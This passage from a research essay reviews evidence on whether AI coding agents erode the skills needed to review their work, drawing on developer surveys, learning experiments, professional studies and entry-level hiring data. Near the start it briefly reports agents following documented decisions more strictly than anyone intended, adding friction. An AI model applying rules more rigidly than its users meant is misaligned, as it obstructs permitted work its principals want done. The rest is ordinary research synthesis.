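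Newman and colleagues asked which other measures had helped most. The top choices were having authors review their own changes first and having them explain what they intended, both of which return some of the work to the author. The next choice was writing down unwritten knowledge about the codebase, which can help both agents and newcomers, but someone who has that knowledge must record it and keep it accurate. One interviewee said that agents sometimes followed documented decisions more strictly than anyone had intended, which increased friction.

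### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude for much of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 percent of it. They tended to delegate tasks whose results they could easily check. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might propose, and that took experience to recognise as dangerous.

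Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it takes the coding skills that people may lose if they rely on it too much. One employee worried less about being unable to do the work alone than about being unable to use AI safely. A senior engineer mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, knowledge they had gained by doing software engineering "the hard way". They thought that if they had used AI earlier in their career, it would have taken a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving instead of accepting whatever the model produced. Some engineers did tasks without Claude to stay in practice.

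Other employees disagreed. One said working with Claude still made them think problems through and had sped up their learning in some areas. Another admitted that their skills were fading but expected to get them back if they ever needed them. This may be realistic, since relearning a skill is usually faster than learning it the first time, but it doesn't apply to juniors who never acquired the skills.

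One engineer rejected the worry about getting rusty because it assumes that coding will someday go back to how it was before AI. That is a good answer to people who fear losing the ability to write code by hand. But the worry about supervision remains as long as somebody has to judge the agent's code, even if nobody writes code by hand again.

Some staff compared the change to earlier ones in programming. High-level languages freed programmers from managing a computer's memory, and most lost their deep understanding of it without disastrous results. But programmers can usually ignore the machine code a compiler produces because the programming language defines precisely what that code should do, and compilers rarely get it wrong. A request in English leaves much more for the agent to decide. The comparison will become more convincing as agents become more reliable. The best models available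 for this study, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, are already well out of date. But someone will still have to notice when a request leaves out something important.

AI also lets people take on work they couldn't have done before. An Anthropic engineer who normally worked on back-end systems built a complex user interface with Claude, which surprised the designers. They could judge the result, but people with that expertise won't always be nearby. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers what AI let them do at work that they couldn't do before. Of 331 answers, 36.9 percent described work that had been out of reach or impractical, though the question invited people to describe benefits. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers may become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge, but they didn't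 measure how many already have.

Anthropic's staff also said Claude had become the first place they took questions, and one person sent it 80 to 90 percent of theirs. A senior engineer was sad that juniors came with questions less often, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their team worked together.

The reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey were more pessimistic. They agreed, by 62 to 19 percent, that their review interactions feel less like mentoring than they used to. One interviewee felt reduced to a "pass through" for language models, because code authors handed review comments straight to their agents. Respondents also agreed, by 50 to 28 percent, that review has become less valuable for learning new coding approaches. They were split on whether it has become less valuable for understanding the codebase,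 which is arguably the knowledge future reviewers will need most.

These reports aren't enough to establish whether juniors end up knowing less. A senior engineer can see that a junior has stopped asking questions, but not what the junior learned from Claude instead. Shen and Tamkin's experiment on learning with AI tests more directly whether juniors learn less. Anthropic's employees had reasons to be positive about their employer's product, and their answers weren't anonymous. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part.

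### What junior developers say

For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. When deciding whether to use AI for a task, most cared more about whether they could check the result than about the deadline or the difficulty. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." The interviewees used AI for page layouts, simple database operations and tests, but preferred to do the work themselves when it involved the system's architecture or business rules.

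Two of them described breaking this rule. One used AI to connect an application to Google Maps without knowing the subject, and still felt uneasy after a colleague reviewed the code. Another let AI write a business rule for a financial project without mastering the rule first. The client noticed the mistake, and the team had to roll back operations.

The rule is sensible, but it depends on juniors knowing what they can't check. Someone who has never heard of seasonal sales or attacker-controlled addresses may feel able to review a report or a login system. The rule also doesn't help juniors learn. If they delegate the tasks they have mastered, they have to master new ones some other way, and many said what they learned through AI was shallower. One feared never becoming as good as programmers who had grown up without AI. Bastos and Ribeiro call this a "formative paradox", because employers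 now want juniors who can judge code, an ability people used to develop by writing it.

Encouragingly, in 12 of the 13 interviews, the juniors' questions to senior colleagues had shifted from how to write something to whether the result fitted the company's conventions, business rules and architecture. Reviewers need this knowledge, and AI tools often lack it. But basic questions used to show mentors what a junior hadn't understood, and Bastos and Ribeiro suggest that mentors may now have to ask about the basics themselves.

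These juniors may overstate how consistently they follow their own rule, since nearly all denied being dependent on AI even though nearly all agreed that it creates dependence in general. Bastos and Ribeiro also recruited many of them through personal contacts, mostly in one region of Brazil, so the interviews don't show how common the rule is.

Larger surveys cover the same worry but don't measure the harm itself. In Jahan and colleagues' survey, 73.0 percent of respondents agreed that AI-assisted development may harm collaboration, learning or the growth of developers' skills. That figure may include people who were worried only about collaboration.

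The supply claim depends most on developers who have only ever reviewed code in workplaces where AI writes much of it. Newman and colleagues had only 209 such developers among their 2,590 respondents, and they say it is still largely unknown whether these reviewers build the same knowledge of a codebase.

### Amazon and senior sign-off

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon's shopping site had suffered several outages, including one of about six hours in which customers couldn't check out or see prices. According to the newspaper, a briefing note for a meeting about the outages described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported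 the sign-off requirement as a fact.

Amazon told Fortune that there was no such requirement, that the meeting was a regular weekly one, and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'Proceed with caution'*. Amazon said in its own statement that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It considered the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have.

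*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the document, and that the reference to AI-assisted changes was gone from the later one. CNBC obtained internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI weren't yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. This doesn't prove that Amazon adopted the sign-off rule. The company may have considered and rejected it, or the Financial Times may have misread a proposal.

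Amazon does seem to have added some review afterward. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of about 335 critical systems. That is compatible with Amazon's denial if the requirement applied to all changes, made with or without AI. Amazon had already begun requiring peer review for access to production systems, the systems customers use, after an earlier incident in its cloud business.

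Even if the Financial Times report was entirely accurate, the sign-off rule would mainly show that Amazon's managers trusted senior engineers more than junior ones. That trust may well have been justified, since experienced people resisted wrong AI suggestions more often in the experiments. But neither the rule nor a few outages can show how many faults senior engineers catch, or how often less senior reviewers had stopped similar mistakes before.

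The one incident that both sides connect with AI also shows how a sign-off rule can fail to catch a mistake. To reject the tool's advice, the engineer had to know that the wiki was out of date. A junior engineer who had recently worked on that system might have known this even if a senior engineer from another team did not. If the engineer read the advice and then wrote the change by hand, a reviewer looking for AI-written code would have had no reason to check it more closely.

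## Evidence on whether skill forms and lasts when AI does the work

A junior who works with AI can produce better work than one who doesn't and still learn less. To find out whether that happens, researchers have to test people without the AI. Most have tested learners after about an hour of practice, though a few have tested lawyers, doctors and pilots after months or years on the job.

### Learning a new programming library

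In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server. Each participant had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. Half could consult an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution, and the rest had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

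The quiz tested whether people could find errors in code, read code and explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code. They left out code writing so that syntax errors wouldn't affect the scores.

The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, and with 26 people in each group the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

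The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin expected this, because both groups had code to read but the AI group ran into fewer errors. The typical participant with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the typical participant without it. People learned how Trio works from some of these errors. For example, a programmer who forgets to write "await" before an asynchronous function gets a warning that the function never ran, but one whose assistant writes the line correctly does not. Fixing the error requires understanding how Trio starts jobs and waits for them, which was on the quiz.

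If this explanation is right, better agents could make learning harder, since they leave juniors fewer errors to puzzle over. But the researchers hadn't planned to compare types of question, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns of use.

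| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the second task | 4 | 22 | 35 |
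| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24 |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the group without AI. The other twelve averaged 33 percent. People chose their own way of using AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, so these results don't show that juniors can use AI safely if they ask for explanations.

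The four people in the last row spent the most time and learned the least, because they relied on the assistant to solve each problem instead of working out what had gone wrong. Code review carries a similar risk, since juniors can pass a reviewer's comments straight to their agent, as one developer in Newman and colleagues' study complained they do. Making people type out the AI's code doesn't look like a remedy, since those who typed it scored no better than those who pasted it.

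The experiment provides less evidence about beginners than its publicity suggests. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years and only four had less than four years' experience. The experiment mainly shows what happens when people who can already program learn a new tool, in this case Trio. The participants were also crowd workers who received a flat fee, were told to work as fast as possible, and had no reason to expect to use Trio again. They therefore had less reason to understand the code than an engineer who will have to maintain it.

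The assistant in the experiment was GPT-4o, now an old model, used through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because they require even less participation. That seems likely for people who hand over the whole task. But an agent could also give a junior worker more time to ask questions, and we can't tell from this experiment how many would use it that way.

In the first pilot study, 35 percent of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. About 25 percent still did after explicit warnings, so the researchers switched to a platform that let them record screens. If a company wants its juniors to practise without AI, asking them may not be enough.

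### Trying before asking

If learning depends on struggling with the problem, the timing of help should matter as well as the amount. Wu, Belem and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). Their 124 participants, all with a university degree, had to put six objects in the only order that satisfied five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again.

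Participants earned one point for each correct puzzle. Two groups could click "Get AI help" to reveal the position of one object. Each click lost them 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. A third group had no help. The "AI" was a simulation that always gave the right answer, so trusting it never led to a mistake.

People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap as when it was expensive (an average of 6.7 requests, compared with 3.3). All three groups got faster over the session. Correctly placed objects per minute rose by 1.95 without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order is consistent with help replacing learning, but the difference between cheap help and no help could be due to chance. The difference was clearer in the last phase, when the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle and the group without help took 92, with no difference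 in accuracy.

About 40 percent of the people who could ask for help never did, so these averages probably understate the effect on people who rely on it.

After accounting for initial ability, Wu and colleagues found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before they asked. The number of requests did not predict improvement. One more minute of independent work, out of the 20, went with 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers afterwards. The evidence is thin, because the 95 percent interval for the effect barely excludes zero and people chose how long to try.

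A school experiment gives firmer evidence that the form of help matters, because the researchers assigned it at random. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Bastani et al. (2025) gave some students an ordinary chat version of GPT-4 for their mathematics practice and others a version that offered hints instead of solutions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that the ordinary version raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered later exam scores by 17 percent, compared with students who had no AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127 percent and had no detectable effect on the exam.

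The loss probably occurred because students asked for answers, copied them and moved on, according to *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* (Bailey, 2026). Both versions used the same model, so a few instructions may be enough to prevent the harm. But the hints didn't detectably improve learning. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the students who got hints had learned more than twice as much as their classmates.

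Later trials have found similar losses. Liu et al. (2026) ran three, with 1,222 people in total. Nachez reports in *Helped by GPT-5, Then Left to Their Own Devices* that participants who practised with GPT-5 and then lost access to it solved 57 percent of problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had practised alone. The GPT-5 group was also nearly twice as likely to give up. Fan adds that the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. The increase in giving up is a concern for review because reviewers aren't told whether there is anything to find.

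### Practice over several years

These experiments were short, and people might adjust with time. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and compete for chess-style ratings, from 2018 to 2025. Users are free to use AI while they practise. Yao distinguishes people who let AI solve the problem from people who solve it themselves and use AI for hints, explanations and checks, though both can end up with the same correct solution.

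Yao couldn't see who used AI and inferred it from a pattern in the practice records: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick retries after a failure. Some users had also competed in the finals of two contests that shut out AI, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics for school students. They first had to pass qualifying rounds, which people who can't program without AI would probably fail.

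Among the 5,283 ordinary users, who had no link to these contests, those who showed the AI pattern more strongly improved less. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, roughly 6 percent of the average gain of 300. Among the 1,407 contestants, there was no clear relationship. The shortfall among ordinary users was largest for those who entered their first rated contest after GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool, launched in June 2021, and it was close to zero for those who started before 2019.

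The relationship was reversed in the ICPC finals. Among contestants who had started after Copilot's launch, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern tended to be on teams that solved more problems. This fits the idea that AI helps people who keep practising and holds back people who don't.

There are good reasons to be cautious. The change in practice habits didn't coincide with the release of Copilot or ChatGPT, and it was larger on fairly hard problems than on the easy ones that AI handled best. With a looser activity requirement for users, the contestants who showed the pattern more strongly also improved significantly less. The ICPC result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, and it involves only 67 people from the newest group, each of whom shares a score with two teammates. Yao did find that, before AI was available, stronger programmers showed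 the pattern slightly less than weaker ones, which suggests that solving more problems at the first attempt isn't simply a sign of skill.

Even taken at face value, the loss is modest. Gaining 282 rating points instead of 300 would hardly leave a programmer unable to check code. The average could include a few people who have stopped learning altogether, but Yao's data don't show how many.

### When people learn from AI

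*Generative AI at work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support staff who got an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with staff who were still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems people solved by about 15 percent on average, and the least skilled gained most. During outages, according to Yao, people who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

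So the staff had learned something lasting. The suggestions drew on the work of the most productive staff, so beginners regularly saw good examples. The staff also stayed in the conversation and could see how customers responded to each reply. A beginner would get neither benefit from an AI agent that dealt with the customer alone. And the staff retained speed at handling chats, which is a different skill from noticing a wrong answer.

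Students can learn facts and concepts from AI too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates read about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, some with AI and some without. The students who used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test taken without it, and the gain was still there a week later. Fan notes that the benefit was concentrated among students who had asked for explanations. Those who had used AI to write text lost their gains once they no longer had AI.

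Professors at the University of Minnesota ran a similar trial with about 100 law students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that using AI early in a project could help students in later stages, when they no longer had it. By then they may have had a clearer version of the law to work from, but they still had to apply it themselves.

AI can also do the checking while the person does the work. In a 968-person trial by Kumar et al. (2026), described by Fan, participants practised responding with empathy while an AI system judged their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, one of the largest gains in this literature. Chess players have trained like this for decades, using a computer that replaces the opponent but leaves them to do all their own thinking. Yao cites a study in which practice against computers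 raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

In nearly all of these cases, the learner still had to do the part that the test later measured. Fan similarly concludes from the wider literature that results seem to depend on who does the thinking, but notes that no experiment has directly assigned who does it. Researchers can't make people think about the hints a tool gives them.

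### Patent lawyers after three months

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial most relevant to the future supply of reviewers, which randomly gave some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms an AI drafting tool. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the lawyers with the tool used it in their daily work as well as in the test tasks, and expert raters scored the results without knowing who had used AI.

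Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that patent drafts were better with the AI tool, by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90 days. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than senior ones.

On day 90 everyone also reviewed and corrected patent drafts without AI, which is much closer to checking an agent's work than a quiz is. Lawyers who had used AI for the three months scored 0.32 standard deviations higher overall, according to the newsletter The Signal, so on average there was no sign that it had eroded their skill. Seniors who had used AI were ahead by 0.45 standard deviations, but juniors who had used it did no better on average than other juniors and more often scored either well or poorly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

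A partner who read only the drafts would have concluded that the juniors were benefiting most. The juniors could make the same mistake. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* that Autor warned young professionals about an "illusion of competence".

The result for juniors is weak evidence, however. Only 24 of them took the unaided test, and just seven of these were in the group without AI, according to a Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). The 95 percent margin of error is therefore about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so a finding of no average gain is compatible with juniors having gained or lost a lot of skill by using the tool. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would require about 175 juniors in each group. Of the 133 lawyers, 42 didn't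 complete the study. Google paid for the study, supplied the tool and employs six of the seven researchers.

### Skilled people who stop practising

People who already have a skill may lose it. The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń et al. (2025) compared examinations that doctors did without AI, before and after their hospitals introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

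That is a fall of about a fifth, in real patients, among doctors who had learned to do the job without AI. The doctor has to notice the growth without anything pointing to it, as a reviewer has to notice a missing line of code.

The study doesn't establish that the doctors lost skill. Gan and Gan note that the doctors' effort, the mix of patients or other conditions may have changed. If hospitals used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the examinations without it would have found fewer even if the doctors were just as skilled. Doctors used to a machine that marks suspicious spots may also search less carefully when it is off. They might drop that habit within days, whereas lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Measuring detection over a few weeks of examinations without AI would help distinguish the habit from lost skill.

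No replication has settled the question. In October 2026, Sánchez still attributed the finding to one before-and-after study and concluded that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

In two randomised trials cited in the same review, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent. Suppose AI raises this share by 9 percentage points when it is on, and lost skill lowers it by 6 points when AI is off. A hospital would then find more adenomas overall unless AI was off in more than 60 percent of examinations. This is only a rough comparison across different studies, but it explains why a hospital might accept some loss of skill. A company that relies on people to catch an agent's mistakes can't make the same calculation, because it needs their unaided skill every time the agent is wrong.

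Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner et al. (2014) found in simulator tests that airline pilots who rely on it keep their hand-flying skills better than the mental skills that manual flight requires, such as working out where the aircraft is and what to do next. Bainbridge had expected both physical skill and ready knowledge to fade without use. Gan and Gan also cite research across many tasks in which accuracy-based and mental skills decayed faster than physical ones. Checking an agent's work is almost entirely mental, so the pilots' retained physical skills give little reason to expect checking skills to last.

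Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Recent flying predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. An earlier simulator study by Ebbatson et al. (2010) also linked manual handling to recent flying. If reviewers are similar, a company can't assume that its most senior engineers will still check work well years after they stop diagnosing problems themselves.

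Neither study assigned practice at random, and pilots who often fly by hand may do so because they are good at it. The results also concern handling an aircraft, so they don't show how quickly an engineer forgets that an attacker can choose the return address in a login system. An engineer may remember a fact like that for decades but lose the habit of looking for a missing check on the address.

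### Surgical trainees beside a robot

The supply claim is mostly about juniors who never get the chance to practise, whereas people in the studies so far had the chance and either took it or didn't. Beane (2019) saw juniors lose that chance when hospitals introduced surgical robots. In Yao's account, the expert surgeon could control the operation from a console, and trainees were needed less. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, though some trainees found other ways to learn.

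The expert surgeons no longer needed their trainees' help, although the hospitals still had both trainees and experts to teach them, and nobody had decided to train fewer surgeons. Software teams could end up in much the same position if a senior engineer with a few agents can finish a project faster than they can explain it to a junior engineer. The junior might keep the job and attend every meeting but never have to diagnose a fault.

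The comparison is imperfect because the robot didn't operate on its own. The surgeon at the console did the work that trainees might otherwise have done. Trainees also can't practise on patients without permission, whereas a junior developer can download a program, break it and repair it at home. Developers may therefore find it easier to replace lost practice, as some of the surgical trainees did. But only some developers will practise on their own initiative, and practising at home doesn't teach them how a particular company's systems interact.

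### What nobody has measured

AI companies have records of millions of conversations, yet those records can't show whether people are learning. Fan calls this the stock–formation gap. The "stock" is the skill people already have, and "formation" is the building of new skill. Usage data mostly cover skilled people at work and show what they asked for and what they received. To measure formation, researchers need to know what a person could do without AI before and after a period of use:

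$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$$

Here *K*<sub>0</sub> is a person's unaided ability at the start, and *K*<sub>1</sub> is their unaided ability later, including what they remember and can apply to new problems. Experiments measure this change, but a typical study includes at most about a thousand people, usually students. Fan found no study of general-purpose assistants that links people's conversations to their own later ability at a meaningful scale.

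Rismanchian et al. (2026), whom Fan cites, analysed 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. Without the supervised tests, students would have appeared to be improving.

Most experiments also test people too soon to show whether skill lasts. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the coding tasks, and Wu and colleagues allowed only a short break. Contractor and Reyes waited a week. In a study by Barcaui (2025), students who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days than students who had studied traditionally, so some losses last at least that long. Nobody knows whether they would remain after a year of working with the same material, or whether people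 would catch up the first time a fault forced them to.

Few of the tests ask people to find errors. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions and the patent lawyers' review task come closest, but neither provides the hit rate and false-alarm rate needed to judge a reviewer. Someone who learned less about Trio may still be able to spot a bad login system, and Contractor and Reyes's students, who knew more facts after using AI, might have been no better at noticing a false one.

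A more basic open question is whether reviewing AI output teaches people to review it. If it does, juniors could learn from the agents' work much as they once learned from their own. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives some reason for hope, because the AI users had code to read and the gap in code reading between them and the other participants was small. A study by Dell'Acqua (2022), which Yao summarises, is less encouraging. Recruiters given a high-quality AI tool became less engaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. Reviewers get little feedback when an agent is nearly always right, because approving everything without reading it usually turns out fine.

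No study has followed juniors until they became the people who approve the work, partly because too little time has passed. If it takes five years to become a competent reviewer, a developer who began working mainly through agents in 2025 won't get there until 2030, after companies have made several more years of hiring decisions. Gan and Gan also point out that nobody has shown how a change in practice affects someone's later ability to detect errors unaided, or how long training takes to restore it.

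## Hiring data on entry-level work

Juniors can learn on the job how to check work only if someone hires them. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employers in several countries have hired fewer young people for the office jobs in which AI is most useful. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

### The size of the decline

The most detailed American figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million people. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million of these employees at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by "AI exposure", an estimate of how far language models could take over their tasks.

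Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, and there would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest. The shortfall of 21 is 19 percent of 110, which is the study's headline figure. About half of the shortfall is growth that didn't happen, and the rest is the fall in the number employed.

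Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. Firms were hiring fewer young people, but those with jobs weren't losing them more often, so the juniors who do get in can still stay and learn.

The losses were largest in occupations where people mostly use Claude to carry out tasks for them, with no similar pattern where people mostly use it as an aid. Young people also did worse in occupations that rely on knowledge from courses and manuals, although this pattern fades after accounting for education. Experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. If AI is causing both patterns, it is making experience more valuable while reducing the number of people who have the chance to gain it.

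In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms instead of occupations. They used LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter once it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, which was 3.7 percent of the sample, but they had about 16 percent of the jobs.

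Junior employment at the adopters began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023 and was about 9 percent lower after six quarters, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. Senior employment showed no similar change. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found a drop of about 9 percent when they compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm, such as a bad year for sales.

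The decline started surprisingly early. In early 2023, language models could draft text and short pieces of code, but no agent could take over a junior employee's job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon, and that hiring could recover if those expectations were too high. Agents have improved so much since then that many of those expectations may have come true.

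France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hires for office jobs. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

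A fall in hiring can mean only that fewer people are leaving. Suppose a firm of 100 people usually loses 15 a year and replaces them with 15 juniors. If only 10 leave, it will hire 10, a third fewer, although no job has disappeared. American workers have been leaving their jobs less often since 2022. Lower turnover hurts young people most, especially in occupations that people enter after a degree, which tend to be the ones exposed to AI. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

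### Separating AI from other causes

American interest rates began to rise at about the same time, in March 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. A tax change that year also stopped companies from immediately deducting research costs, including software development. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first results in August 2025, Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026).

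Researchers can't observe these years without AI, so they look for cases where AI and the rival cause should have had different effects. For example, higher interest rates hurt construction badly, though it is hardly exposed to AI. If interest rates explained the gap, it should shrink when researchers compare occupations that are equally sensitive to rates.

The table shows such comparisons in the ADP data. Each figure shows by how many percentage points employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The columns use firms with records going back to 2018 and 2021, respectively.

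| Differences between occupations taken into account | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap. The measure of that sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. But the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and started to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the same explanation using unexpected changes in monetary policy, and found no sign that juniors at firms adopting AI were more sensitive to them than juniors elsewhere.

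To test the effects of over-hiring and the tax change, Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations and, separately, technology firms. The gap hardly changed, so the technology industry alone can't explain it. But exposed jobs in general boomed during the pandemic. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The end of the boom accounts for the first 13 points of that fall but not the other 17.

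Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap by half or more, and none of the figures in the last two rows of the table is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But if AI is best at what universities teach, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without education as the ends of a range. Among occupations with few graduates, they also found that the most exposed had shrunk while the least exposed had grown, which education alone doesn't explain.

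In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) present the strongest challenge to the AI explanation, arguing that remote work explains more of the decline. Remote work makes juniors harder to supervise and can slow their learning, so employers have less reason to hire them. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. When they analysed AI exposure and suitability for remote work separately, high levels of each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

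The two causes are hard to separate because they affect mostly the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both exposure to AI and ability to work from home, and electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. Researchers have to rely on the exceptions, such as bank tellers, who are fairly exposed to AI but can't work from home, and family therapists, who can work from home but are less exposed to AI.

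In the ADP data, accounting for remote work barely reduces the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll data and defined juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and defined them by job level. Either difference may explain the disagreement, which neither team claims to have settled.

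If remote work, rather than agents, is the main cause of the decline in entry-level hiring, the entry points to skilled work are still narrowing, but companies could counter this by putting juniors and seniors in the same office. That might also help the juniors they already have. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which engineers received 18.3 percent more feedback when they worked near their colleagues.

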